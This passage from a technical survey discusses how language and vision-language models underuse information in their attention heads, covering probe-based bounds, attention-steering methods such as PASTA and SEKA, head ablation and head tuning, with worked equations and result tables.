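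Let $u$ be the true share of errors in which the vectors contain enough evidence for the right answer. Let $d$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects it, $d_-$ the same share after adding noise, and $d_+$ the share after blurring the surroundings. The theorem is

$$1 - \frac{1-d}{1-d_-} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_+}.$$

To derive the lower bound, let $q$ be the probability that the probe detects no evidence when the evidence is absent. The errors without detection include these cases, so $1 - d \ge q(1-u)$. The rate $q$ is unknown, but the researchers assume that it is at least as high as the rate of non-detection on noisy images, $1-d_-$. Noise only weakens the evidence, so the probe should fail to detect it at least as often when there is none. Replacing $q$ with $1-d_-$ and rearranging gives the bound. The upper bound works the same way, with the assumption that the probe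 detects evidence that is present at least as often as it does on the images with blurred surroundings.

In an invented example, the probe detects the evidence in 80 per cent of errors, in 40 per cent after noise and in 90 per cent after blurring the surroundings. The lower bound is then $1 - 0.20/0.60$, or about 67 per cent, and the upper bound is $0.80/0.90$, or about 89 per cent. If the assumption were wrong and $q$ were only 0.40 rather than 0.60, the lower bound would fall to 50 per cent.

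The published lower bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. The upper bounds are less useful, because blurring the surroundings barely increased detection.

The assumption can fail if the probe relies on a cue that the noise also destroys. A model might recognise a banana in deep shade without extracting its colour, and the probe might still detect "yellow" in the banana's vectors because bananas are usually yellow. Noise would make the banana harder to recognise and remove this false detection, so $1-d_-$ would be higher than $q$ and the lower bound would be too high. Such cases may be fairly rare among errors, because the same association would often lead the model to answer "yellow" correctly.

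Substituting the published estimates into $1-d \ge q(1-u)$ shows how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Failures to use evidence remain the majority of LLaVA's errors unless the probe reports evidence in more than about 69 per cent of the cases where there is none. For Qwen, the limit is about 40 per cent, so the conclusion is considerably safer for LLaVA. Both are small, older models, and the study covers only simple properties of a single object, so the percentages may not apply to counting, spatial relations or newer systems.

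### Information that a model cannot use

The bounds allow for probe errors, but even a perfect probe can read information that the model cannot use. Suppose one direction in a vector encodes colour, but every later matrix maps that direction to zero. A probe trained on labelled examples could recover the colour, but no change in attention would let it affect the answer. Under the theorem, the resulting error would still count as a failure of use, because $u$ depends only on what the vectors contain.

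VELens is less open to this objection than most probes. An ordinary probe learns a separate weight for every entry of a long vector, so it can pick out any pattern that matches the labels. VELens reads the vectors through the model's own output matrix and learns only one weight per layer. It could also detect a value left out of its training when it was trained on the other values in the same category. The evidence is therefore in a form that the output matrix can turn into the right word. But the model normally applies that matrix only after the last layer, at the position where it predicts the answer. The heads that read the traffic light's tokens in earlier layers may respond to other directions in the vectors.

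Intervening on attention can show whether the model is able to use the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the pre-softmax score from every question token to every image token on the object, in all layers and heads. This multiplies the weight of those tokens relative to all others by about 7.4, so an object that had 5 per cent of a head's attention would receive about 28 per cent.

The intervention corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence, and 12 per cent of the others. Some corrections are probably luck, since a model that switched at random from a wrong colour to another listed colour would be right 10 per cent of the time. The difference between the two rates is better evidence that the model can use what the probes detect, although images on which the probes succeed may also be clearer, and errors on them easier to correct for other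 reasons.

The extra attention also turned 4.74 per cent of right answers into wrong ones. Adding 1 instead of 2 reduced this to 3.26 per cent, and adding 3 raised it to 9.99 per cent. The researchers chose 2 because it was the largest of these values that kept the figure below 5 per cent. At this strength, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has detectable evidence in 80 per cent of its errors would gain about nine correct answers and lose about three. Like forced attention, the method requires someone to mark the relevant tokens, so the researchers present it as a proof of concept rather than a practical way to steer attention.

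About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The model may have had no way to use that evidence, the extra attention may have been too weak, or other components may have outweighed it. A test that raises attention in all heads at once can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Values lost in long prompts

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* instead places its probe where the model is about to answer. In one task, a prompt states that KEY1 is "apple" and, after some filler text, that KEY2 is "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1. In another, the prompt gives the same key three values in succession and asks for the first. The answer is always one of about 50 known words. The filler also repeats a wrong candidate word 12 times to make the task harder.

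The researchers distinguish errors in which the model outputs a wrong candidate from those in which it outputs something else, such as punctuation. Most of Qwen2.5-3B's errors in the probe experiment were wrong candidates. For those errors, the researchers used a linear probe to try to read the right word from the last layer's vector at the answer position.

| Task | Tokens in each stretch of filler | Model ranks the right word first among the candidates | Probe finds the right word when the model names a wrong one |
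|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

The headline result of 74 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing, comes from the easiest of the four settings. The probe recovered much less in the other three. Its failures there do not prove that the word was missing, because the probe had only about 400 training examples for about 50 words.

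*Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes the gap with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $V$ be the right word, $H$ the last layer's vector and $Y$ the candidate the model ranks highest. The available information is $I(V;H)$ and the used information is $I(V;Y)$. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so

$$I(V;Y) \le I(V;H).$$

The probe's prediction $f(H)$ also comes from $H$ alone, so its information about $V$ can't exceed the available information either. If the probe's predictions contain more information about the right word than the model's answers do, the model must be leaving information unused, and researchers can conclude this without knowing exactly how much is available.

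A choice among 50 equally likely words contains about 3.91 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An accuracy of 25.5 per cent guarantees that the model uses at least 0.45 nats, and the same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 73.9 per cent. These figures do not by themselves prove a gap of 1.87 nats, because the probe's accuracy was measured only on the model's errors and the model may be using more than 0.45 nats. For example, a model that always named the word after the right one in a fixed list would never be correct, but its answers would fully identify the right word. Such a hidden code is implausible here because the errors often followed a bias towards recent words.

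This probe reads the vector at the answer's position, so the right word had already reached that position, and some heads must have attended to the word or to another token that had received it. The probe found the right word in 8.3 per cent of these errors at the middle layer and 73.9 per cent at the last, so much of the information probably arrived in between. These errors resemble the outweighed gender in the opening table. After the last layer, the model only applies its output matrix, so there is no later head to redirect. The objection about unusable information therefore applies here too, since a different output matrix could have extracted the word but the model has only its own.

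The researchers also corrected the errors by restating the right value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. On the task with two keys and 1,024 tokens in each stretch of filler, correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. On a more natural note-lookup task at 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose from 82 to 100 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and from 43 to 60 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

This fix changes the prompt rather than a head. Someone who already knows the right value has to restate it close to the question, so a model that merely repeated the nearest value would also pass the test. The researchers designed two controls to rule this out, using a wrong value or an irrelevant statement in the same format, but they report results only for the right value. Those results show that the model can report a nearby value, but not that it could have used the original, distant copy.

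### When other components outweigh a correct signal

If one head adds 2 to the score of "sie" but the rest of the model adds 3 to the score of "es", the model writes "es", even though a probe could read the head's contribution perfectly. More attention from that head might correct the answer, but so might removing whatever supports "es".

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found an early example of such a conflict. They gave models up to 40 example texts with either correct or systematically wrong labels, then asked for the label of a new text. They used the logit lens to read the model's highest-scoring label after every layer. Accuracy generally rose with depth when the example labels were correct, but when they were wrong it rose at first and then fell in the later layers.

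The later heads caused most of the loss of accuracy in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, the full model averaged 37.4 per cent accuracy. Removing all layers after the 16th raised accuracy to 47.7 per cent, and removing only the heads in those layers raised it to 47.6 per cent. Removing only the feed-forward networks in those layers raised it to just 38.0 per cent. Halawi and colleagues identified heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads reduced the difference in accuracy between prompts with right and wrong labels by an average of 38.9 per cent across 14 datasets.

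Part of a model can therefore perform better than the whole, and some training methods exploit this. But the correct signal in GPT-J was incomplete, because its accuracy without the late layers was still well below the 65.5 per cent that the full model reached with correct labels. Removing the late heads didn't help the larger GPT-NeoX, whose accuracy went from 45.2 to 44.4 per cent. And when every example has a wrong label, copying the pattern is arguably the correct response to the prompt.

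In the long-prompt experiments, the feed-forward networks looked more harmful than the heads. The researchers ran each prompt with random filler, where the model usually succeeds, and with filler that repeats the wrong word, where it fails. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the right word's lost lead returned. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18 per cent of the lost lead. Copying the output of the last feed-forward network made the lead worse by 20 per cent. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* concludes that late attention restores the right word while late feed-forward networks corrupt it.

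The negative figure means that the feed-forward network's output favoured the right word less in the successful run than in the failed run. Another explanation for this is a counterweight like those Ahmad and colleagues found in other models, which would oppose the right word in the successful run and the wrong word in the failed run. Such a counterweight would reduce the model's confidence without causing the error.

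Removing single heads gives more direct evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, on the task with three values for one key, removing head 25-2 raised the right word's logit by 0.51 relative to its competitor, so that head was working against the right answer. Removing head 22-3 lowered it by 0.32, so that head was supporting the right answer. Only increasing attention to the right value would leave the opposing head in place.

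The prompt can also change which signal determines the answer. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a request to complete a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 per cent of the claims when they were presented alone, but only 10.0 per cent inside a task. Depending on the model, 19 to 90 per cent of the claims it had corrected alone went uncorrected inside a task. Part of this drop comes from models following instructions, because the requests discouraged unsolicited comments.

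Chen and colleagues compared 134 such pairs inside Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors at the false claim were almost identical in both conditions (cosine similarity above 0.99), and the model assigned the words of the claim about the same probability. These probabilities do not show that the model had marked the claim as false, since a model can also assign low probability to true statements. But the model corrected the claim when it stood alone, starting from nearly the same vectors, so the vectors in the other condition probably also contained enough information for a correction.

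The attention to the claim differed more. Inside a task, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in layers 3 to 11 as it did alone, but 2 to 2.3 times as much in layers 19 to 27. By then, the vectors at the last token had separated into one group that led to corrections and another that led to compliance. Chen and colleagues infer that the late attention comes after the response is settled. Their first method supports this: adding a vector that points towards correction in the middle layers raised the correction rate from 0 to 58.2 per cent. A fair test of that method also needs true claims, because a model pushed towards correcting might dispute those too. Their other method, which strengthens the claim's vectors at the final layer, also restored many corrections. That would be surprising if the middle layers had already settled the response.

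## Redirecting attention while the model runs

Forced attention measures what a head could contribute if it always attended to the right words. Attention steering applies the same idea when using a model, by shifting attention toward chosen tokens during a run. It doesn't change the model's weights, so an engineer can switch it on for one prompt and off for the next.

The engineer has to choose which tokens to favour, which heads to change, how strongly to change them, and when. The change can apply while the model processes the prompt (the prefill phase), while it generates the answer, or during both.

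### How a larger score becomes a larger share

The simplest method adds a constant $a$ to the pre-softmax scores of the chosen tokens, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by $e^a$. If the chosen tokens together had a share $S$ of the head's attention, their new share is

$$S' = \frac{e^a S}{e^a S + 1 - S}.$$

Suppose a head gives "Fledermaus" 3 per cent of its attention and $a$ is 2. The noun's weight grows by a factor of 7.39, from 0.03 to 0.222, while the other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.97. The total is 1.192, so the noun's share is 0.222/1.192, or about 19 per cent.

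| Original share | a = 2 | a = 4 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| 3% | 18.6% | 62.8% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 99.4% |

Forced attention gives the chosen tokens the same share in every example, but when a constant is added to their scores before the softmax, their final share depends on how much attention the head already gave them. Adding 6 raises a passage's share from 0.1 per cent to just over a quarter. If the head already gave the passage 30 per cent, adding 6 leaves almost no attention for anything else.

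An engineer can also rescale the attention scores after the softmax. PASTA, the method that *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced, lets a user mark part of a prompt and then shrinks the scores of all the other tokens. If their scores shrink by a factor of $\alpha$, and the head's scores are divided by their new total so that they sum to 1 again, the marked tokens' share becomes

$$S' = \frac{S}{S + (1-S)/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha S}{\alpha S + 1 - S}.$$

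This is the earlier formula with $a = \log \alpha$. Shrinking the other tokens' attention weights a hundredfold has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the marked tokens' pre-softmax scores, and would raise the attention on "Fledermaus" from 3 to about 76 per cent.

The two methods have the same effect on attention but need different amounts of computation. Modern systems use programs such as FlashAttention, which calculate attention in blocks and never store the full table of scores. PASTA edits that table, so it can't use these programs.

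### Editing the keys

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid the table by changing the keys before the model computes any scores. In its basic form, their method, SEKA, replaces the key $k$ of each marked token with

$$k' = k + gPk,$$

where $P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions, and $g$ is the gain. The edit multiplies that part by $1+g$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For a query $q$, the pre-softmax score becomes

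$$\frac{q \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} + g\,\frac{q \cdot Pk}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The added term depends on the query, so the edit can increase or decrease attention. Suppose the selected directions contribute 2 to a raw score of 3. With $g = 0.5$, the score rises to 4. If they contribute −2 to a score of −1, the score falls to −2 and the token receives less attention.

To find the directions, Li and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence alone, after a relevant question and after an irrelevant one. In one example, the sentence described a portfolio manager who "allocates capital across equities and bonds", and the irrelevant question asked what a climate model simulates. They recorded the keys of the answer word, "capital", in all three prompts. For each head, they computed the cross-covariance between the keys without a question and the keys after the relevant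 question. They decomposed this matrix into directions ordered by strength and kept enough of the strongest to account for a set share of the total. The full method averages the edit based on these directions with a second edit, which uses the weakest directions from the comparison with the irrelevant question.

These directions may not represent relevance. The strongest directions in such a cross-covariance may be those along which keys are generally large. In some settings, Li and colleagues kept directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the total, which may come close to lengthening the whole key.

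The control with random directions supports this suspicion for Qwen3-4B. On a test where the model must follow a marked sentence, it scored 45.0 without steering, 99.0 with the learned directions and 95.0 with random ones. A random projection enlarges the existing match between query and key on average, which could explain most of the gain from steering. However, Gemma 3 12B scored only 63.1 on the same test with random directions, compared with 98.9 with the learned ones.

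### Choosing heads by their effect or by their keys

PASTA chooses heads by trying them. For each of several tasks, the researcher steers one head at a time, measures performance on a small training set and ranks the heads. The final set contains only the heads that rank among the top $k$ on every task:

$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcap_{i=1}^{m} R^{(i)}_{1:k}.$$

This search can find an underutilised head because it measures the effect of steering each head, regardless of what the head normally attends to. It has to evaluate every head separately for each task, which took about two hours in Li and colleagues' experiments.

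SEKA takes one or two minutes to select which key-value heads to steer. For each head, it measures how far, on average, the answer tokens' keys move when an irrelevant question replaces a relevant one, and it steers only the heads above a threshold. In the Qwen3 models, the largest shifts were in the middle and later layers. Each key-value head supplies keys and values to several attention heads, so one edit affects the whole group.

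Whether steering helps can depend on the choice of heads. Li and colleagues ran PASTA on Qwen3-4B with heads from PASTA's own search and with heads derived from the key shifts. On the marked-sentence test, the model scored 97.2 with the heads from PASTA's search and 82.6 with those from the key shifts. On a test of changing pronouns in a text, the unsteered model scored 93.1. Steering the heads from PASTA's search lowered that to 47.2, while steering those from the key shifts raised it to 95.8.

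### Heads that locate evidence

Another approach selects heads that direct attention from a question to the evidence for its answer. A head may favour a passage because of its position or its unusual words, whatever the question is. To remove this preference, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, run each example again with an uninformative question. If $u_i$ is the attention a head gives to the evidence in example $i$, averaged over the question's tokens, and $u_i^{\varnothing}$ is the same quantity with the uninformative question, the head's score over $N$ examples is

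$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i - u_i^{\varnothing}\right).$$

Suppose one head gives the evidence 30 per cent of its attention with the real question and 28 per cent with the uninformative one, while another gives it 12 per cent and 1 per cent. Subtracting the uninformative figure from the real one gives the first head a score of 0.02 and the second a score of 0.11. The second head is therefore more useful for finding the evidence relevant to a particular question, even though it gives that evidence less raw attention.

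To test the heads they had selected, Wang and colleagues removed them from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes text, images, video and sound. They hid a spoken number in a long video and asked the model for it. With all its heads intact, the model gave the exact number in 98.3 per cent of cases. Removing the top-scoring 5 per cent of heads reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 96.9 per cent.

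The model needs these heads, but a high score does not show that more attention would help, as with the average attention scores in Maka and colleagues' tests. The score also misses most underutilised heads, because a head that ignores the evidence whichever of the two questions is asked scores close to zero.

### Results when a person marks the text

Li and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks in which the relevant text was already marked. In CounterFact, the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by saying that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player and is currently a baseball player. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. In Bias in Bios, the model has to identify a person's occupation from a biography, and the marked first sentence states it. In pronoun changing, the marked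 text is an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they", and the score combines the share of pronouns changed with the share of other words preserved.

| Model and task | No steering | Asterisks around the text | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bias in Bios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronoun changing | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
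| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Bias in Bios | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pronoun changing | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 |

The PASTA figures come from the best of three ways of choosing heads, yet PASTA lowered Gemma's score on pronoun changing by 25 points. SEKA improved all six results, and its large advantage over plain asterisks was on CounterFact. On four of the results, it beat asterisks by about eight points at most, and sometimes by less than two.

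CounterFact also shows the danger of highlighting a false statement. Many of its "new" facts are false, such as Garnett's baseball career, and the test counts the model as correct if it repeats them. The rise in score from 39 to 99 therefore means that steering can make a model repeat a highlighted falsehood instead of what it learned in training. This is useful if the highlighted sentence is a real update, but the model will also follow an incorrect sentence if a user highlights it.

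Li and colleagues tuned SEKA's settings separately for each model and task. For pronoun changing in Gemma 3 12B, the gain that worked best on the development data was −0.5, so the edit shrank the selected part of the key. A gain of the same sign can therefore help in one model and hurt in another. Performance also fell when the gain was too large or when the method steered too many or too few heads.

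A variant called AdaSEKA reduces the number of settings to tune from four to two. It stores directions learned from four datasets and combines them according to how well each set matches the query of the prompt's last token. It scored 99.0 on CounterFact with Qwen3-8B. On pronoun changing with Gemma 3 4B, it scored 93.8, compared with 81.5 for SEKA and 41.3 for the unsteered model. Two of the four datasets came from the training portions of the benchmarks, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it works on unfamiliar tasks.

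SEKA adds little to running time or memory use. With prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per example without steering, 0.58 with SEKA, 0.82 with AdaSEKA and 1.58 with PASTA. For batches of ten, peak memory was 27.6 gigabytes without steering and 27.7 with SEKA, but 43.2 with AdaSEKA and 50.8 with PASTA.

### Marking a region instead of a sentence

Users often know only roughly where the answer is. Li and colleagues tested this case with prompts of 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Language models tend to find such a passage more easily near the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. When they steered the Qwen3 models' attention toward roughly the fifth to the 25th passage, accuracy for answers in that region rose substantially, although the models still had to find the right passage among about 20 others.

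Steering toward all 30 passages slightly worsened the original problem, and most of the gains were at the beginning or end. Highlighting every passage gives the model no information about which one matters. PASTA generally performed worse than the unsteered model, whether it highlighted the middle or the whole text.

Directing more attention to the middle of the context can also reduce accuracy when the answer is near the start or end. Applying SEKA with small gains to 41 or 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads made accuracy more even across positions, without a significant loss at either end. The best number of heads may differ for other model sizes.

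### Telling a search agent which passage matters

A search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches for information, reads the results and decides what to do next. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger attention to the right search result would help such an agent complete its task.

To find heads that attend to evidence, they measured each head's attention from the question's last token to the answer's tokens in the retrieved text, averaged it over 100 HotpotQA inputs, and chose the heads with the highest averages. In DeepDiver-7B, a model built for searching, they selected only two heads, 18-22 and 17-0. They then added a constant to the selected heads' pre-softmax scores for tokens in the gold passages, which annotators had identified as containing the evidence.

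| Tokens favoured | When | a = 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gold passage | Prefill only | 11% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Whole gold passage | Throughout | 11% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Exact evidence only | Prefill only | 11% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Exact evidence only | Throughout | 11% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 16% |

At the highest setting, which multiplies the passage's weight by about 403, success rose from 11 to 19 per cent. Favouring the whole passage worked better than favouring only the exact evidence, perhaps because the surrounding words help the model interpret it. Success was still rising at the highest setting, so the experiment does not show at what point steering becomes excessive.

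Steering during prefill worked as well as steering throughout. During prefill, the question's tokens can gather information from the passage, and the model can use their stored keys and values while it generates the answer. An engineer may therefore be able to steer only during prefill and then let the model generate normally.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Tan and colleagues do not say how many examples they used in this test. The whole percentages would fit a sample of 100, in which case the gain is eight tasks. If steering fixed eight failures and caused no new ones, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If it fixed 14 and caused six, that probability would be about 12 per cent. The steady rise with steering strength makes chance a less likely explanation, but every setting used the same examples. The researchers also do not report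 a control that steers toward a wrong passage.

Even with this help, the agent failed 81 per cent of the tasks, and a working agent would not know which passage to favour.

### Using the structure of the prompt

Sometimes the prompt specifies which tokens belong together. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) give each rule of a logic puzzle a label in the prompt, such as "Rule14", and use the labels in worked examples of the reasoning. When a label appears in the reasoning, the rule it stands for may be far back in the text.

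Their method strengthens attention from a label to the words of its own rule and can block attention from it to the other rules. For the pairs it strengthens, it adds

$$c \times \text{median}(H) + b$$

to the pre-softmax score, where $\text{median}(H)$ is the median of the head's raw scores, and $c$ and $b$ are settings. Using the median adapts the change to each head. Taken literally, though, the formula weakens the connection in a head whose median is negative, unless $b$ makes up for it. To block a pair, the method adds minus infinity, which reduces the attention score to zero.

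The researchers choose heads by the shape of their attention patterns. They mark every attention score above a threshold and check whether the marks form diagonal lines, which appear when a head attends from each token to itself or copies a phrase word by word. This selects 7 to 20 per cent of the heads. The researchers apply steering only during prefill, so it affects references to rules in the worked examples but not in the reasoning the model then writes.

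The labels alone determine the pairs, so no one has to know which rule solves the puzzle. The gains were much smaller than on CounterFact. With labelled prompts, Qwen3-32B improved from 79.67 to 82.50 per cent on ProofWriter, a set of 600 puzzles (17 more right answers), and from 88.00 to 89.67 per cent on 300 ordering puzzles (five more). Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, did not change on ProofWriter and lost 0.4 points on another test.

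Most of these differences are too small to mean much alone, but accuracy rose in 23 of 27 comparisons across three models, two prompt formats and up to five tests. It fell in two and stayed the same in two. Nguyen and colleagues found that large constants unrelated to a head's own scores could reduce accuracy, especially on ProofWriter. Changing 30 to 40 per cent of the heads sometimes raised accuracy more, but it was also more likely to make the model worse.

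### Letting the model find the evidence

Without a person or a prompt structure to identify the evidence, a method has to find it and may choose wrongly. Suppose it finds the right passage with probability $p$, a right highlight raises accuracy by $G$ points and a wrong one lowers it by $L$ points. The expected change is

$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(G+L)$. If a right highlight adds 8 points and a wrong one costs 4, the method has to be right more than a third of the time. At 55 per cent, the net gain would be 2.6 points, about a third of the gain with perfect highlights. It could be smaller still if the model mostly finds the evidence on questions it already answers correctly.

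*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) introduced AutoPASTA, which first prompts the model to name the sentence containing the key evidence. The model may not copy the sentence exactly, so the method finds the closest match in the text, then steers attention toward it while the model answers. The user no longer has to highlight the evidence, but the method requires an additional round of generation, and a misunderstanding of the question can affect both rounds.

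The model's attention can also identify the evidence without any generated text. *Look Twice* (2026), a method for questions about images with accompanying text, averages the attention scores of each sentence's tokens. It filters out attention sinks, which would otherwise cause highlights unrelated to the question. It then uses the resulting scores to highlight each sentence, keep it as supporting context or discard it. Highlighting changes the prompt without modifying the heads.

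A fixed highlight can be too narrow for one question and too broad for another. *Layers, Sinks, and Scaling* (2026) therefore adjusts how much evidence it highlights for each example and updates the highlighted text as the model generates its answer. This could help with a question that needs one passage to identify a person and another to find that person's birthplace.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) instead gives the model written commands for changing what it can see. In global mode, the model chooses a chunk of the document to examine. In focus mode, it extracts a short fact from that chunk, and in local mode it reasons from the extracted facts with the document hidden. If it finds a fact is missing, it has to return to global mode and choose another chunk.

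### Using attention to select search results

Tan and colleagues' main method uses evidence-locating heads to decide which search results an agent keeps in its prompt. It runs a batch of passages with the question and again without it, and subtracts the second set of attention scores from the first. For each passage, it keeps only the increases and scales them to sum to 1. If $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the increase and the passage has $n$ tokens, each head gives it the score

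$$\frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log n}.$$

The score is high when the increase spreads over many tokens. In a passage of eight tokens, an increase spread evenly over four of them gives a score of $\log 4/\log 8$, or 0.67, while an increase on a single token gives 0. Tan and colleagues reasoned that real evidence usually involves several words, such as a name, a relation and a date, whereas an accidental match may involve only one.

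On sets of five search results, the method ranked a passage with evidence above one without it 83.2 per cent of the time. This fell to 79.6 per cent when the attention from the run with no question was not subtracted, and adding up the increases instead of measuring their spread gave 75.0 per cent. Using two random heads gave 45.7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. One weakness of the score is that it ignores the size of the increase, so it can rank a passage highly for a tiny increase spread over many words.

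Over five runs of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search tasks, the method raised DeepDiver-7B's average success from 13.7 to 17.4 per cent and cut the tokens processed per task from 177,000 to 55,000. It sets aside uncertain passages so that the agent can recover them later, which limits the damage from a wrong choice. For the larger OpenResearcher-30B, success changed from 53.2 to 53.0 per cent in one run. DeepDiver's gain is more relevant to real use than the rise from 11 to 19 per cent, because no one told the agent where the evidence was. But the gain comes from removing text, so it does not show how well steering would work with passages selected the same way.

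### Switching off heads linked to wrong answers

An engineer can also silence heads that might interfere with the right answer. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried this with StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They grouped each head's attention patterns by similarity, then trained a classifier to predict from the groups whether the model's next token would be right. The classifier was correct 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, to find the heads most strongly linked to right or wrong answers. They then set those heads' outputs to zero.

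For each task, they tested 1,000 predictions that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. The best result came from the 15-billion-parameter model on predicting the end of a line, where switching off a small number of heads produced 271 more right answers overall, a gain of 13.6 percentage points. The largest gain on completing text strings was 112 answers.

Accuracy also rose when Katzy and colleagues switched off heads linked to right answers, so the link to wrong answers does not explain these gains well. A head's pattern may help predict an error without causing it. On the end-of-line task, the right token is always a line ending, so an intervention that made the model end lines more often would also raise the score. The researchers suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, but they did not test this.

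The three-billion-parameter model has 720 heads. After switching off 100 from one end of the ranking, or 200 from the other, it got every answer on text strings wrong, including those it had previously got right. Switching off random heads caused a more gradual decline in performance.

The equal numbers of right and wrong answers also make the best result look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. A net gain of 271 from 1,000 answers of each kind means that $f - h = 0.271$. For a model that is normally right 80 per cent of the time, the change in accuracy would be

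$$0.2f - 0.8h = 0.054 - 0.6h.$$

The intervention could add at most 5.4 points, and it would cause a net loss if it spoiled more than about 9 per cent of the right answers. The same problem affects any steering method used on every question, including Veikherman and colleagues' image intervention, because a better model has more right answers to spoil.

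## Training a model to use its heads better

Attention steering affects only one run, and someone has to mark the right tokens each time. Head tuning makes the change permanent by training a head's queries and keys until it attends to the relation without steering. Mąka and colleagues tried this in 2024 on four of the heads that had responded to forced attention.

### How head tuning works

The researchers train only one head's query and key matrices and freeze the rest of the translation model. Training can therefore change only how much weight the head gives each token, not what the head writes from that token.

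The training target comes from forced attention. For each example, an untouched copy of the model supplies the head's original pre-softmax scores $H^0_{ij}$, and the formula for $C = 0.99$ supplies the score $x$ that the cue would need. The target for token $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the cue,} \\ H^0_{ij} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average squared difference between the head's current scores and these targets. In the earlier example of a head with a score of 0 for the cue and 1, 1 and 2 for the other tokens, the targets are 7.15, 1, 1 and 2. Keeping the other targets at their old values discourages the head from changing its preferences among the remaining tokens.

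During training, the loss uses an annotation that marks which noun is the antecedent, but the head never receives that annotation. The loss can therefore fall only if the two matrices learn to use whatever in the tokens' vectors distinguishes an antecedent from other words. After training, the same matrices produce a high match for the antecedent in new text without annotations.

Mąka and colleagues first compared attention scores after the softmax, but this slightly lowered the BLEU score, so they switched to pre-softmax scores. The switch has another advantage, which follows from the softmax formula. With a loss of $(S-C)^2$ on the cue's attention score, the training signal on its pre-softmax score is

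$$2(C-S)\,S(1-S).$$

This contains the same factor $S(1-S)$ that makes ordinary training slow to redirect a neglected head. With $C = 0.99$, the signal is about 13 times weaker when the cue gets 1 per cent of the attention than when it gets 50 per cent. If the loss is instead applied to the pre-softmax scores, the signal is twice as strong at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent, because the score is further from its target.

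The annotated examples came from the toolset behind the ctxPro dataset. The toolset uses predefined rules to find context-dependent words, and it produced 8,347 pairs of pronoun and antecedent from the translated talks in IWSLT 2017.

### How much of the forced gain survives

The table shows how many percentage points each head added to OPUS-MT's accuracy on German pronouns when tuned and when forced.

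| Head | The German pronoun attends to | No context | One sentence | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-6-4 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | 4.96 of 5.71 | 3.73 of 5.18 | 2.96 of 7.20 |
| d-6-6 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | 2.62 of 3.21 | 1.66 of 2.83 | 1.10 of 3.60 |
| d-6-7 | German antecedent, as input | 2.79 of 3.00 | 2.34 of 2.89 | 1.86 of 3.64 |
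| c-5-1 | English pronoun | 2.29 of 2.75 | 2.33 of 2.43 | 2.15 of 2.56 |

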